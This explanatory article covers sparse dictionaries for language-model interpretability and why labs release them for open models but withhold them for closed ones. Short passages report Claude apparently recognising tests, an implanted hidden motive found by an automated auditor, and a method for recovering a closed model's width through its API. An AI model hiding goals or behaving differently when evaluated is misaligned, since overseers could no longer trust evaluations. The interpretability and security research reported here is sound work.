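# Why AI labs release sparse dictionaries for small open models but not for their flagship systems

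## What a sparse dictionary is and why it needs its model

A sparse dictionary is a small neural network that researchers use to look inside a language model. They train it on recordings of the larger model's internal activity, and it rewrites that activity as a short list of parts that a person can often understand one at a time. For example, one part may be active on mentions of San Francisco and another on errors in computer code. The technique belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

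Google DeepMind has published dictionaries for its Gemma models, and OpenAI has published them for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Anyone can download the weights of these models (the learned numbers that determine what a network computes). The dictionaries that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 and Anthropic trained on Claude remain private, as do the weights of both models. How a dictionary works helps explain this pattern, because what an outsider could do with a private dictionary depends on whether they also have its model.

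### Activations, and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. All the models named here are transformers, which pass this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the running vector and adds its own result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its number of entries is the model width, D. The vectors that a model computes while processing text are called activations. A model's weights are stored in a file, but its activations exist only when the model runs, and they depend on the text.

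Interpreting a language model one neuron (a single unit inside a layer) at a time mostly fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that no single label fits, because it is active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation in which a network represents each "feature" (roughly, a property of the input) as a direction in the space of activations, and packs in more directions than the space has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When all five were frequently active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent from four inputs in five, it kept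 four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of its neighbours, but the confusion does little harm if features seldom occur together. A high-dimensional space can hold many more features than a plane because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

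If the account is even partly right, the things worth reading in a model are directions, and there are more of them than entries in the vector. Nobody knows in advance where these directions point, so researchers use a dictionary to try to find them.

### Encoder, decoder and a worked example

The usual kind of dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$, with D entries, into a much longer list $f(x)$ with M entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$, written $\hat{x}$:

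$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The two matrices $W$ and the two offset vectors $b$ are the dictionary's weights. Each of the M positions in the list is a latent, and each latent's direction is its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which has D entries. The reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of a few of the many directions, plus a constant. The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros, and the labs have used different versions of it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, set negative values to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of GPT-2 small and GPT-4, kept the k largest values and discarded the others. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google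 DeepMind's first large release, discarded every value below a threshold learned separately for each latent.

Training pulls in two directions. The reconstruction should be close to $x$, and few latents should be active. In the Gemma Scope version the quantity to minimise is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active latents}),$$

where $\lambda$ is a price per active latent that the researchers choose.

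Suppose a model has width 3, its dictionary has five latents, and the residual stream at some token is $x = (1.6,\ 1.3,\ 1.0)$. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same five directions as the decoder, all offsets are zero, and any score below 0.6 counts as zero. A latent's score is then the sum of the entry-by-entry products of its direction with $x$. Latent 1 has direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, so its score is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.3 + 0 × 1.0 = 2.0.

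| Latent | Direction | Score | Value after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.68 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | −0.44 | 0 |

Two latents are active. The decoder adds 2.0 times the first direction to 1.0 times the third and gets $\hat{x} = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 1.0)$. The error is $x - \hat{x} = (0.4,\ -0.3,\ 0)$, whose squared length is 0.25, about 5% of the squared length of $x$. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would activate latent 2 at 0.5 and make the reconstruction exact, but three latents would then be active. The third latent is worth adding only if $\lambda$ is below 0.25.

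Real dictionaries make the same trade on a much larger scale, with a fair amount of error. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was missing. The missing part affects what the model does. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the output of their 16-million-latent dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

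A transcoder is closely related to an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a layer's MLP (the block that contains the layer's neurons) from the MLP's input, so its latents imitate what the MLP computes. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that this makes it easier to trace how one latent feeds into another across layers, because the direct connections between transcoder latents are linear when the model's attention patterns are held fixed.

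### Labels and steering

Training produces latents without names. To name one, researchers run the model on a large body of text, pass the activations through the encoder, and read the passages on which that latent is strongest. Latent number 31,164,353 in Anthropic's largest dictionary is strongest on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues called it the Golden Gate Bridge "feature". Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the unit that training produced and "feature" for the concept that researchers suppose the language model represents, so researchers who label a latent are claiming that it matches such a concept.

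Nobody can inspect millions of latents by hand, so language models do much of the labelling and checking. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages for each of four selected latents, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all the strongest activations fitted the label, but the weak ones fitted less well. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on a discussion forum, notes that the median passage that activates the Golden Gate latent is rated "irrelevant" in Anthropic's own data. Templeton and colleagues answer that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That seems a reasonable defence of the label as a description of the latent at full strength, but a poor one if the label is meant to describe everything the latent does. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is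 active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high score to an explanation of this unit that covered every "stop".

Even so, latents are much easier to label than neurons. In automated tests by Templeton and colleagues, randomly chosen latents scored clearly higher for interpretability than randomly chosen neurons. They also found that 82% of a random sample of latents in the 1-million dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

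Reading passages shows what a latent responds to, but not whether it has any effect. Steering tests for an effect by raising or lowering the latent while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream at each token into the dictionary's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one latent in the reconstruction to a chosen value, add the error back, and let the later layers continue from the altered vector. In the worked example, setting latent 3 to 5.0 changes the reconstruction to (1.2, 1.6, 5.0). Adding the error back gives (1.6, 1.3, 5.0), which goes on to the next layer and differs from the original vector only along latent 3's direction.

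Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was set to ten times its highest recorded value. Setting a latent for errors in code to three times its maximum made the model respond to a correct program with an invented error message. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model respond to a faulty program with the output the program would have given without the fault. At around a hundred times the maximum, however, the model typically breaks down into nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes these early experiments as a way to verify labels, but the same procedure also changes what a model will do.

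### What works without the model

The encoder formula takes one input from outside the dictionary, the activation vector $x$, and only the model can turn text into $x$. Someone who has every weight of Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary, but neither Claude 3 Sonnet's weights nor a supply of its activations, cannot find out which latents are active on a new sentence. Steering requires even more access. A developer could in principle send activations to outsiders, who could then run the encoder themselves, but to steer the model they would also need a way to put the altered vector back into it while it runs.

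A sparse dictionary generally doesn't work on activations from a different model. If the other model's width is different, the multiplication $W_{\text{enc}}\,x$ is undefined. If the widths match, the directions will still be wrong. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Applying a random invertible transformation to these vectors, and its inverse to the weights that come next, produces an identical model with completely different axes. They say the same is true of the residual stream. Two models could therefore agree on every output, and a dictionary fitted to one would still produce garbage on the other. Closely related models are an exception. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries for the base version of Gemma 2 9B did almost as well on the chat version as dictionaries trained on the chat version itself, judging by how little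 they disturbed the model's predictions. The chat version is the base version after further training, which evidently leaves most directions unchanged.

Someone with only the dictionary's weights can still count the latents and measure the angles between their directions. In the table above, the direction column alone shows that latents 1 and 3 are at right angles and that 2 and 4 point partly opposite ways, with a cosine similarity of −0.64 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). The other two columns need $x$. In a real dictionary, these angles reflect meaning. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the Golden Gate latent, and more loosely related places further off. They also found that a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But they knew which latents were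 about San Francisco because they had run Claude on text. Without labels, someone with the weights could see that some latents lie close together but would have little idea what they were about.

Comparison also works between dictionaries for the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) paired the latents of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted a latent as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches latents between layers without using any text, and finds that decoder directions alone work about as well as encoder and decoder directions together. Such matches are suggestive at best. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that two latents can agree in direction but differ in the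 texts that activate them, their effects on outputs or their explanations, and that only direction can be read from the weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) go furthest in relying on the weights, interpreting latents without any activation data. They still test their claims by switching latents off inside a running model, and they use Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which anyone can download.

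A feature browser is a web page that shows outsiders passages on which each latent is active, but does not include the weights. OpenAI published one for its GPT-4 dictionary, and Anthropic published similar pages for Claude 3 Sonnet, with the passages that activate each latent most strongly and random samples from weaker activation bands. A visitor can judge whether a label fits the passages shown but cannot add others. Anthropic drew its examples from two public collections that contain none of the dialogue-format data used to fine-tune Claude, so the examples may not reveal the role of a latent that matters mainly in conversation.

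The code-error latent was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, which fits "typo" as well as it fits "error in code". Templeton and colleagues ruled out "typo" by giving Claude new inputs. The latent was inactive on misspelt English prose but active on programs that divided by zero. A visitor to the browser who suspected that the label was wrong could look for similar examples among the displayed passages, but could not measure the latent's activity on new inputs.

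## What has been released, what has been withheld, and what the labs say

A lab that has trained a dictionary can publish the method, the code, a feature browser, the dictionary's weights and the model itself. A lab that publishes only two or three of these can truthfully say it has shared its work, so it matters what each one lets an outsider do.

- The method is the recipe, usually set out in a paper: the training objective, the settings and the tests. Researchers who know it can train a similar dictionary on any model whose activations they can record.
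- The code saves those researchers much of the engineering, and it settles details that papers leave vague.
- A feature browser lets a visitor compare a label with the passages on display.
- The dictionary's weights let someone run the encoder on new activations, provided they have a source of activations.
- The model's weights are that source. They also let outsiders steer the model and train dictionaries of their own.

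Outsiders who lack only the dictionary can therefore make up for it, but those who lack the model cannot.

| Dictionaries | Method | Code | Feature browser | Dictionary weights | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet: about 1, 4 and 34 million latents (May 2024) | Public | None announced | Public | Private | Private |
| OpenAI, GPT-4: 16 million latents (June 2024) | Public | Public | Public | Private | Private |
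| OpenAI, GPT-2 small: full suite (June 2024) | Public | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope: Gemma 2 (2024) | Public | Tutorial code | Public | Public | Public |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2: Gemma 3, 270M to 27B (December 2025) | Public | Tutorial code | Public | Public | Public |

Both OpenAI rows come from one announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). OpenAI released its GPT-2 small dictionaries, code for using them, and a visualizer that covers both GPT-2 and GPT-4. For GPT-4's 16 million latents, outsiders received only the paper, the code and the visualizer. The same team used the same method on both models and announced the results on the same day, so team, method and timing cannot explain why OpenAI treated the two differently. But the models differed in several ways. GPT-2 small was open, tiny and five years old, while GPT-4 was closed,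 much larger and in commercial use. These two cases alone cannot show which difference mattered.

Anthropic had published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet two weeks earlier. Templeton and colleagues' latent counts overstate what the larger dictionaries contain. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were never active, leaving roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million that were active at least once.

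All three dictionaries read the residual stream only at the model's halfway point. Google DeepMind's releases cover far more of each model. The first Gemma Scope covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B version (the numbers are billions of parameters, or weights). McDougall and colleagues then covered every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and added tools for the chat-tuned versions. Their release also includes cross-layer transcoders, which read the residual stream at one layer and predict what the MLPs add at that layer and later ones. McDougall and colleagues believe it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

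Gemma Scope 2 lets researchers follow a computation through Gemma 3 from the first layer to the last. Even if Anthropic published its three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries together with the model, they would show only which latents are active at the model's midpoint. Researchers would have to train more dictionaries to learn how the model computed those latents or what later layers do with them.

Neither Gemma Scope release covers Gemini, Google's commercial line of models. Google DeepMind does not appear to have publicly described a dictionary for Gemini, so outsiders cannot tell whether one exists. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about dictionaries they had trained, which is the only reason outsiders know those dictionaries were withheld.

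### Newer tools, released for open models only

Anthropic has since built three more interpretability tools, and each time it has divided its releases in much the same way.

Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in 2025. The method produces an attribution graph, a partial map of the steps between a prompt and the model's next word. The points on the graph are mostly transcoder latents, and the arrows show how strongly one latent increases or decreases another's activation. Anthropic demonstrated the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller commercial models, using transcoders that it trained for that model and has not released. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) later announced a library that draws these graphs for open-weight models, with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as examples. The Gemma graphs use transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project.

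Users of the library can generate a graph for their own prompt, guess what a latent does, and test the guess by changing the latent's value and seeing whether the output changes as expected. The library's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a tutorial that repeats findings from Anthropic's original study and runs on free cloud hardware. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts the graphs for people who do not want to run code.

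Natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation vector into ordinary English, followed in May 2026. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of the model being studied. One copy stays frozen and supplies activations. The second, the verbalizer, is trained to describe an activation in words, and the third, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Like the short list of active latents in a sparse dictionary, the description has to carry enough information to recover the vector.

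Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview while testing them before release. The descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic's researchers say they look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. Outsiders cannot repeat this work on Claude, but they received the training code and finished autoencoders for several open models. A commenter in instagraham's online thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists these as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B.

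The verbalizer and reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder are retrained copies of the model under study. Publishing the pair for Claude Opus 4.6 would mean publishing two altered versions of the model, so Anthropic's decision to keep the model closed also rules out releasing the autoencoder. A sparse dictionary contains no copy of its model, so Anthropic could publish one without releasing Claude's weights, and whether to do so is a separate decision.

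The third tool, the Jacobian lens, is closer to a dictionary in this respect. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes using Jacobians to find, for every word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. Applied to a new activation, the lens lists words that Claude has not written but appears to be working with. In one test, researchers asked Claude how many legs the web-spinning animal has. The lens showed "spider" before Claude answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

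A fitted lens is a collection of directions that Anthropic could separate from Claude, as it could a dictionary. Anthropic released the code and a demonstration on open-weight models, but announced no lens for Claude. The download page *Jacobian Lens* offers lenses already fitted to particular models with Anthropic's code, under a licence that allows almost any use.

OpenAI later published work on a different approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, its researchers trained new language models that resemble GPT-2 but have nearly all their weights forced to zero, hoping that a network with fewer connections would be easier to understand. Because these models were built for research, studying them doesn't raise the question of what to disclose about a commercial model.

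As of early October 2026, no dictionary appears to be public for any Claude or Gemini model, for GPT-4, or for any of GPT-4's closed successors.

### Size and openness

The best-known private dictionaries are for Claude 3 Sonnet, which was not Anthropic's flagship. Customers were using Sonnet when the study appeared, but Templeton and colleagues call it Anthropic's medium-sized production model, and Claude 3 Opus was the largest of its generation. Withheld dictionaries are therefore not limited to flagship models.

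Claude 3.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's smallest line of models, is a clearer case. Anthropic has trained both sparse dictionaries and transcoders for it. The natural language autoencoder study used the dictionaries in an experiment where an automated investigator had to find a hidden motive that researchers had deliberately given a variant of Haiku. The investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used natural language autoencoders without access to the data that had implanted the motive, and in fewer than 3% when it used other interpretability tools, including SAEs. Anthropic released no dictionary for Haiku, so belonging to a lab's smallest line is evidently not enough to get a model's dictionary released.

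Some fairly large models have public dictionaries. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, published SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. It used the same SAEs in its commercial product, which lets customers find latents and use them to control a model. Goodfire could train its own dictionaries because Meta had already published the models' weights.

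| Model | Developer | Parameters | Model weights | Public dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | 124 million | Open | From OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 billion | Open | From Andy Arditi |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google DeepMind | 27 billion | Open | From Google DeepMind |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 30 billion | Open | From Alibaba |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 70 billion | Open | From Goodfire |
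| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Closed | None known |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Closed | None known |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Closed | None known |

The undisclosed sizes limit the comparison. Haiku is small beside other Claude models, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it is smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Even so, no closed model in the table has a public dictionary, whatever its size relative to the developer's other models.

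OpenAI does not appear to have released any sparse dictionaries for its recent open models. Keeping the weights secret could hardly be the reason, because OpenAI has published them. *Introducing gpt-oss* presents gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters in total, but both are mixture-of-experts models that use only a fraction of their weights on each token (5.1 billion and 3.6 billion respectively), so they take less computation to run than the totals suggest. The dictionaries listed for the smaller model on Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) are by Andy Arditi, an interpretability researcher. They date from September 2025 and have about 131,000 latents per layer. Neuronpedia added pages of example passages and automatically generated labels.

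An open model does not always come with a dictionary from its developer. OpenAI's interpretability researchers may have moved on to other methods, or nobody may have thought a gpt-oss dictionary worth the effort. Its absence had little effect on outsiders, because Arditi could make one without permission. An individual did the same for one of Alibaba's newer models in *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a set of 64 dictionaries, one for each layer, trained on programming text. A developer's refusal to publish a dictionary therefore limits outsiders mainly when the model is closed.

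A developer whose best model is open would provide a cleaner test. If it published dictionaries for its small models but withheld the one for its best model, the secrecy of the model could not be the reason. Alibaba looks like a candidate because it publishes dictionaries as well as many open models under the Qwen name. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen-Scope, which has 14 sets of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. A third-party summary, *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, lists five dense models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 35 billion.

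Qwen-Scope leaves out Alibaba's largest models, including the open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and the still larger Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba has offered only through its own services. Alibaba is therefore not an ideal test case, because, much like Google DeepMind, it has released dictionaries for small and moderate-sized open models but not for its strongest closed one.

On this evidence, a model's openness predicts whether outsiders can get a dictionary for it much better than its size does. Size may still affect which open models get a dictionary from their own developer. The largest model in the table with one has 30 billion parameters, and Goodfire, not the developer, made the dictionary for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Large open models without a developer's dictionary are common enough that cost or lack of interest could be part of the explanation.

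### What the labs have said

Anthropic has come closest to giving a reason. Templeton and colleagues write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They say some of their choices in the publication reflect this, and their three examples are not reporting the model's size, leaving the units off certain plots, and using a simplified tokenizer. The quoted reasons are about the model, and the examples do not include keeping the dictionaries' weights private.

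The passage shows that Anthropic thinks its reasons for keeping the model closed also apply to what it publishes about the model. The same reasons would naturally cover the dictionaries, which contain far more detail about Claude than the units on a plot do. But this is an inference, though a short one, and the wording doesn't make clear how much weight "safety" and "competitive" reasons each have.

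The study refers readers to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) for its thinking on safety in publication. There, Anthropic says it has focused on steadily releasing safety research that is broadly valuable to others. A reader's summary in the discussion thread *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* divides the company's work into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models more powerful, and Anthropic does not publish it. "Alignment capabilities" research is mostly about making chatbots behave better and supervising them at scale. "Alignment science" includes interpretability and attempts to find faults in the alignment methods. Sparse dictionaries are interpretability research, so Anthropic would share them if the kind of research decided what it publishes.

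Another reader questioned whether the line should be that simple. Stanford researchers had just published Hyena, a language model design meant to handle long texts with much less computation, and had credited Anthropic's interpretability work as an inspiration. The reader wondered whether more interpretability research should stay private, since it could evidently also speed up capabilities.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, replied that Anthropic does not regard any research area as "blanket safe to publish". It considers releases "on a case by case basis", weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities. Difficult cases go through a formal review. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe to publish.

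Olah's comment is from 2023, before the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries existed, and it describes a procedure that could have led to publication or secrecy. It does rule out the idea that Anthropic always publishes interpretability results because they are safety research. It also suggests that someone at the company who favoured releasing a dictionary would need to show that the benefit to safety outweighed the help it might give to people building more capable models. Olah's stated test does not mention commercial harm to Anthropic, whereas the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet gives competition as a reason for keeping the model closed.

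Anthropic's staff have sounded more open in conversation. Olah has said on a podcast that the company plans to share its safety work and does not want to hoard what it learns. Nick Joseph, also of Anthropic, has said the company publishes as much detail as it can and invites other labs to reproduce the results. This is a fair description of how it shares the method. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could read the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet and train a comparable dictionary on their own models. But they could not reproduce Anthropic's findings about Claude, and a university researcher without a large model could reproduce even less.

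OpenAI gives no reason for treating its two sets of dictionaries differently. It hopes the paper will make it easier for other researchers to train dictionaries at scale, which is a reason to publish the method, and it offers the visualizer as a way to get a sense of what the latents might stand for. It also plans to test whether the latents can help monitor and steer its frontier models. One could read commercial interest into that plan, or concern about misuse, since a latent that helps a developer steer a model could help others steer it too, but OpenAI states neither motive.

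The developers that publish dictionaries have explained why they do so, but not why they don't publish them for their flagship models. McDougall and colleagues want outside researchers to use Gemma Scope 2 to audit AI agents and to study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations and sycophancy. They cite work that the first Gemma Scope supported, including studies of hallucination and of secrets that a model knows but does not reveal. These reasons would apply to Gemini as well, perhaps with more force, since far more people use it.

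Alibaba puts more weight on improving models. Alibaba Cloud describes using latents to reduce stray Chinese words in Qwen's English answers and endless repetition in its output. It also uses them to classify training data and to find benchmarks that test the same abilities twice. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) says its developers hope that public SAEs will help others study unexpected behaviour and connect interpretability with practical improvements. If these claims hold up, Alibaba is giving away something commercially useful. That does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic would lose nothing by doing the same, because the Qwen models that Qwen-Scope describes were already available to download.

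Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said since 2024 why it still withholds the weights of its private dictionaries. The more specific explanations come from outsiders, who infer that a dictionary might reveal something about the design of a closed model, help people misuse it, or give its owner an advantage over rivals. Anthropic's phrase about safety and competition is compatible with all three. Outsiders also infer that cost is a reason, but neither lab has named it as one, and it does not easily explain why they kept dictionaries they had already trained.

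## What a dictionary would reveal about a closed model

Outsiders sometimes say that labs keep these dictionaries private because publishing them would expose secrets about the models. This explanation depends on a dictionary encoding facts about its model, the developer keeping those facts confidential, and the developer being harmed if they became public. Each premise holds to some degree, but the one about harm is the weakest.

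### Working out the width from a file

Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has exactly 33,554,432 latents. Each latent has D numbers in the encoder and D in the decoder. Suppose that D, the model width, is 8,192 (a hypothetical figure) and that the file uses two bytes for each number. Ignoring the offsets, the two matrices take up

$$2 \times 33{,}554{,}432 \times 8{,}192 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2^{40}\ \text{bytes},$$

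which is one tebibyte. Anyone who saw the size of the file could run the sum backwards, because dividing $2^{40}$ by 4 × 33,554,432 gives 8,192. Anthropic's smallest dictionary, with 1,048,576 latents, would serve just as well at 32 gibibytes. In practice nobody would need to do the division. Files of this kind normally list the shape of each matrix, and nobody can run the encoder without knowing how many entries it expects.

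The width alone does not determine a model's size. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from its width, D, and its number of layers. With the paper's default settings, each layer has about 13 × D² parameters, or 0.87 billion at a width of 8,192. A model of that width would have about 35 billion parameters with forty layers and about 70 billion with eighty, not counting the weights that handle the vocabulary. A mixture-of-experts model could be several times larger at the same width.

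A careless label on a single-layer dictionary could disclose how many layers the model has, even though the dictionary itself doesn't contain that number. If Anthropic named a Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary file "layer 40", readers who knew that the dictionaries come from the middle of the model could conclude that it has about 80 layers.

### Directions and training data

The directions in a dictionary show which concepts a model places close together and how finely it divides a subject. A rival could compare them with directions from its own model, but this would be weak evidence that, say, Claude draws finer distinctions in organic chemistry. The number of latents on a subject also depends on the text researchers used to train the dictionary and on how many latents they allowed. Anthropic's larger dictionaries, for example, contain extra latents for San Francisco. It is also unclear how a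 rival would use such a comparison to build a better model.

Latents could also hint at a model's training data. If a dictionary has a latent for an obscure programming library, the model has presumably read about that library. The example texts in a feature browser are weaker evidence, because they come from the text researchers used to train the dictionary, which may not be in the model's own training data. Anthropic used public collections for this text. A lab that used private conversations or licensed books would have more reason to worry about publishing the examples, but it could release the dictionary's weights without them.

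People can also learn about training data by asking a model questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes asking successive models about Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest. Claude's training data must have included something quite detailed about Hackergame. A dictionary latent labelled "hacking contests" would be much vaguer evidence of that.

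### What the labs hid in their papers

Both labs kept design details out of their dictionary papers. The omissions that Templeton and colleagues acknowledge include two seemingly minor ones, the plot units and the real tokenizer, that could each prevent an inference about Claude. The computation needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of latents, the number of training steps and the model width. A plot that gave the computation in absolute units could therefore let a reader who knew the number of latents and training steps solve for the width. Anthropic also colours its example passages token by token, so using the real tokenizer would show where Claude splits its text.

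Gao and colleagues were similarly careful in what they disclosed about GPT-4. They plot the compute spent on dictionaries as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and describe smaller models from the same family only by their relative pretraining compute. They name the layer they studied in GPT-2 small, layer 8, but say only that the GPT-4 layer is five-sixths of the way through the model.

A reader who knew GPT-4's width could learn more from these relative figures. Gao and colleagues report training the 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens, and the width would let the reader estimate how much computation that took. If the reader also knew what fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute this was, dividing the estimate by that fraction would give the pretraining compute, which OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 technical report. Publishing the dictionary's weights would have revealed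 the width and so undercut the care taken in the paper to limit disclosure.

### Recovering the width through a public interface

OpenAI's response to a security study is better evidence that it considers the width confidential. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that paying customers could work out the width of several closed models. A language model's last step turns a vector of D numbers, where D is the width, into a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4). Because the scores all come from the same D numbers, they can vary in only D independent ways, and anyone who collects enough of them can calculate D. The interfaces of the time exposed enough information about token probabilities for customers to do this.

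Carlini and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's models with its permission, and OpenAI confirmed that they got every width right. The queries cost $1 or $2 for each of the three smallest models, and about $200 and $800 for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. The method was nearly exact on open models, but it gave 757 for GPT-2 small, whose width is 768, because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions where the method measures them. A dictionary file for GPT-2 small gives the width of 768 directly.

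The team published the widths of ada (1,024), babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536) because OpenAI had deprecated those models and disclosure could no longer do harm. It withheld the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request. OpenAI evidently considered the width of a model in current use worth protecting, but was less concerned about deprecated models. By that standard, the widths of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet should be less sensitive today than in 2024, unless newer models share them.

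An estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width became public despite the request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found much the same weakness and, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width at about 4,096. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650, but reasoned that errors could only raise the measurement and that widths are usually powers of two. They added that most known models of width 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, though gpt-3.5-turbo could have many more if it was a mixture-of-experts model.

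OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. By autumn 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving any access to token probabilities, and only for a handful of models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025). Later accounts differ somewhat on how much remains visible. Ellis and colleagues say most providers now show only the probability of the chosen token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) concludes that real interfaces still expose enough scores to leak information a developer might expect to be hidden.

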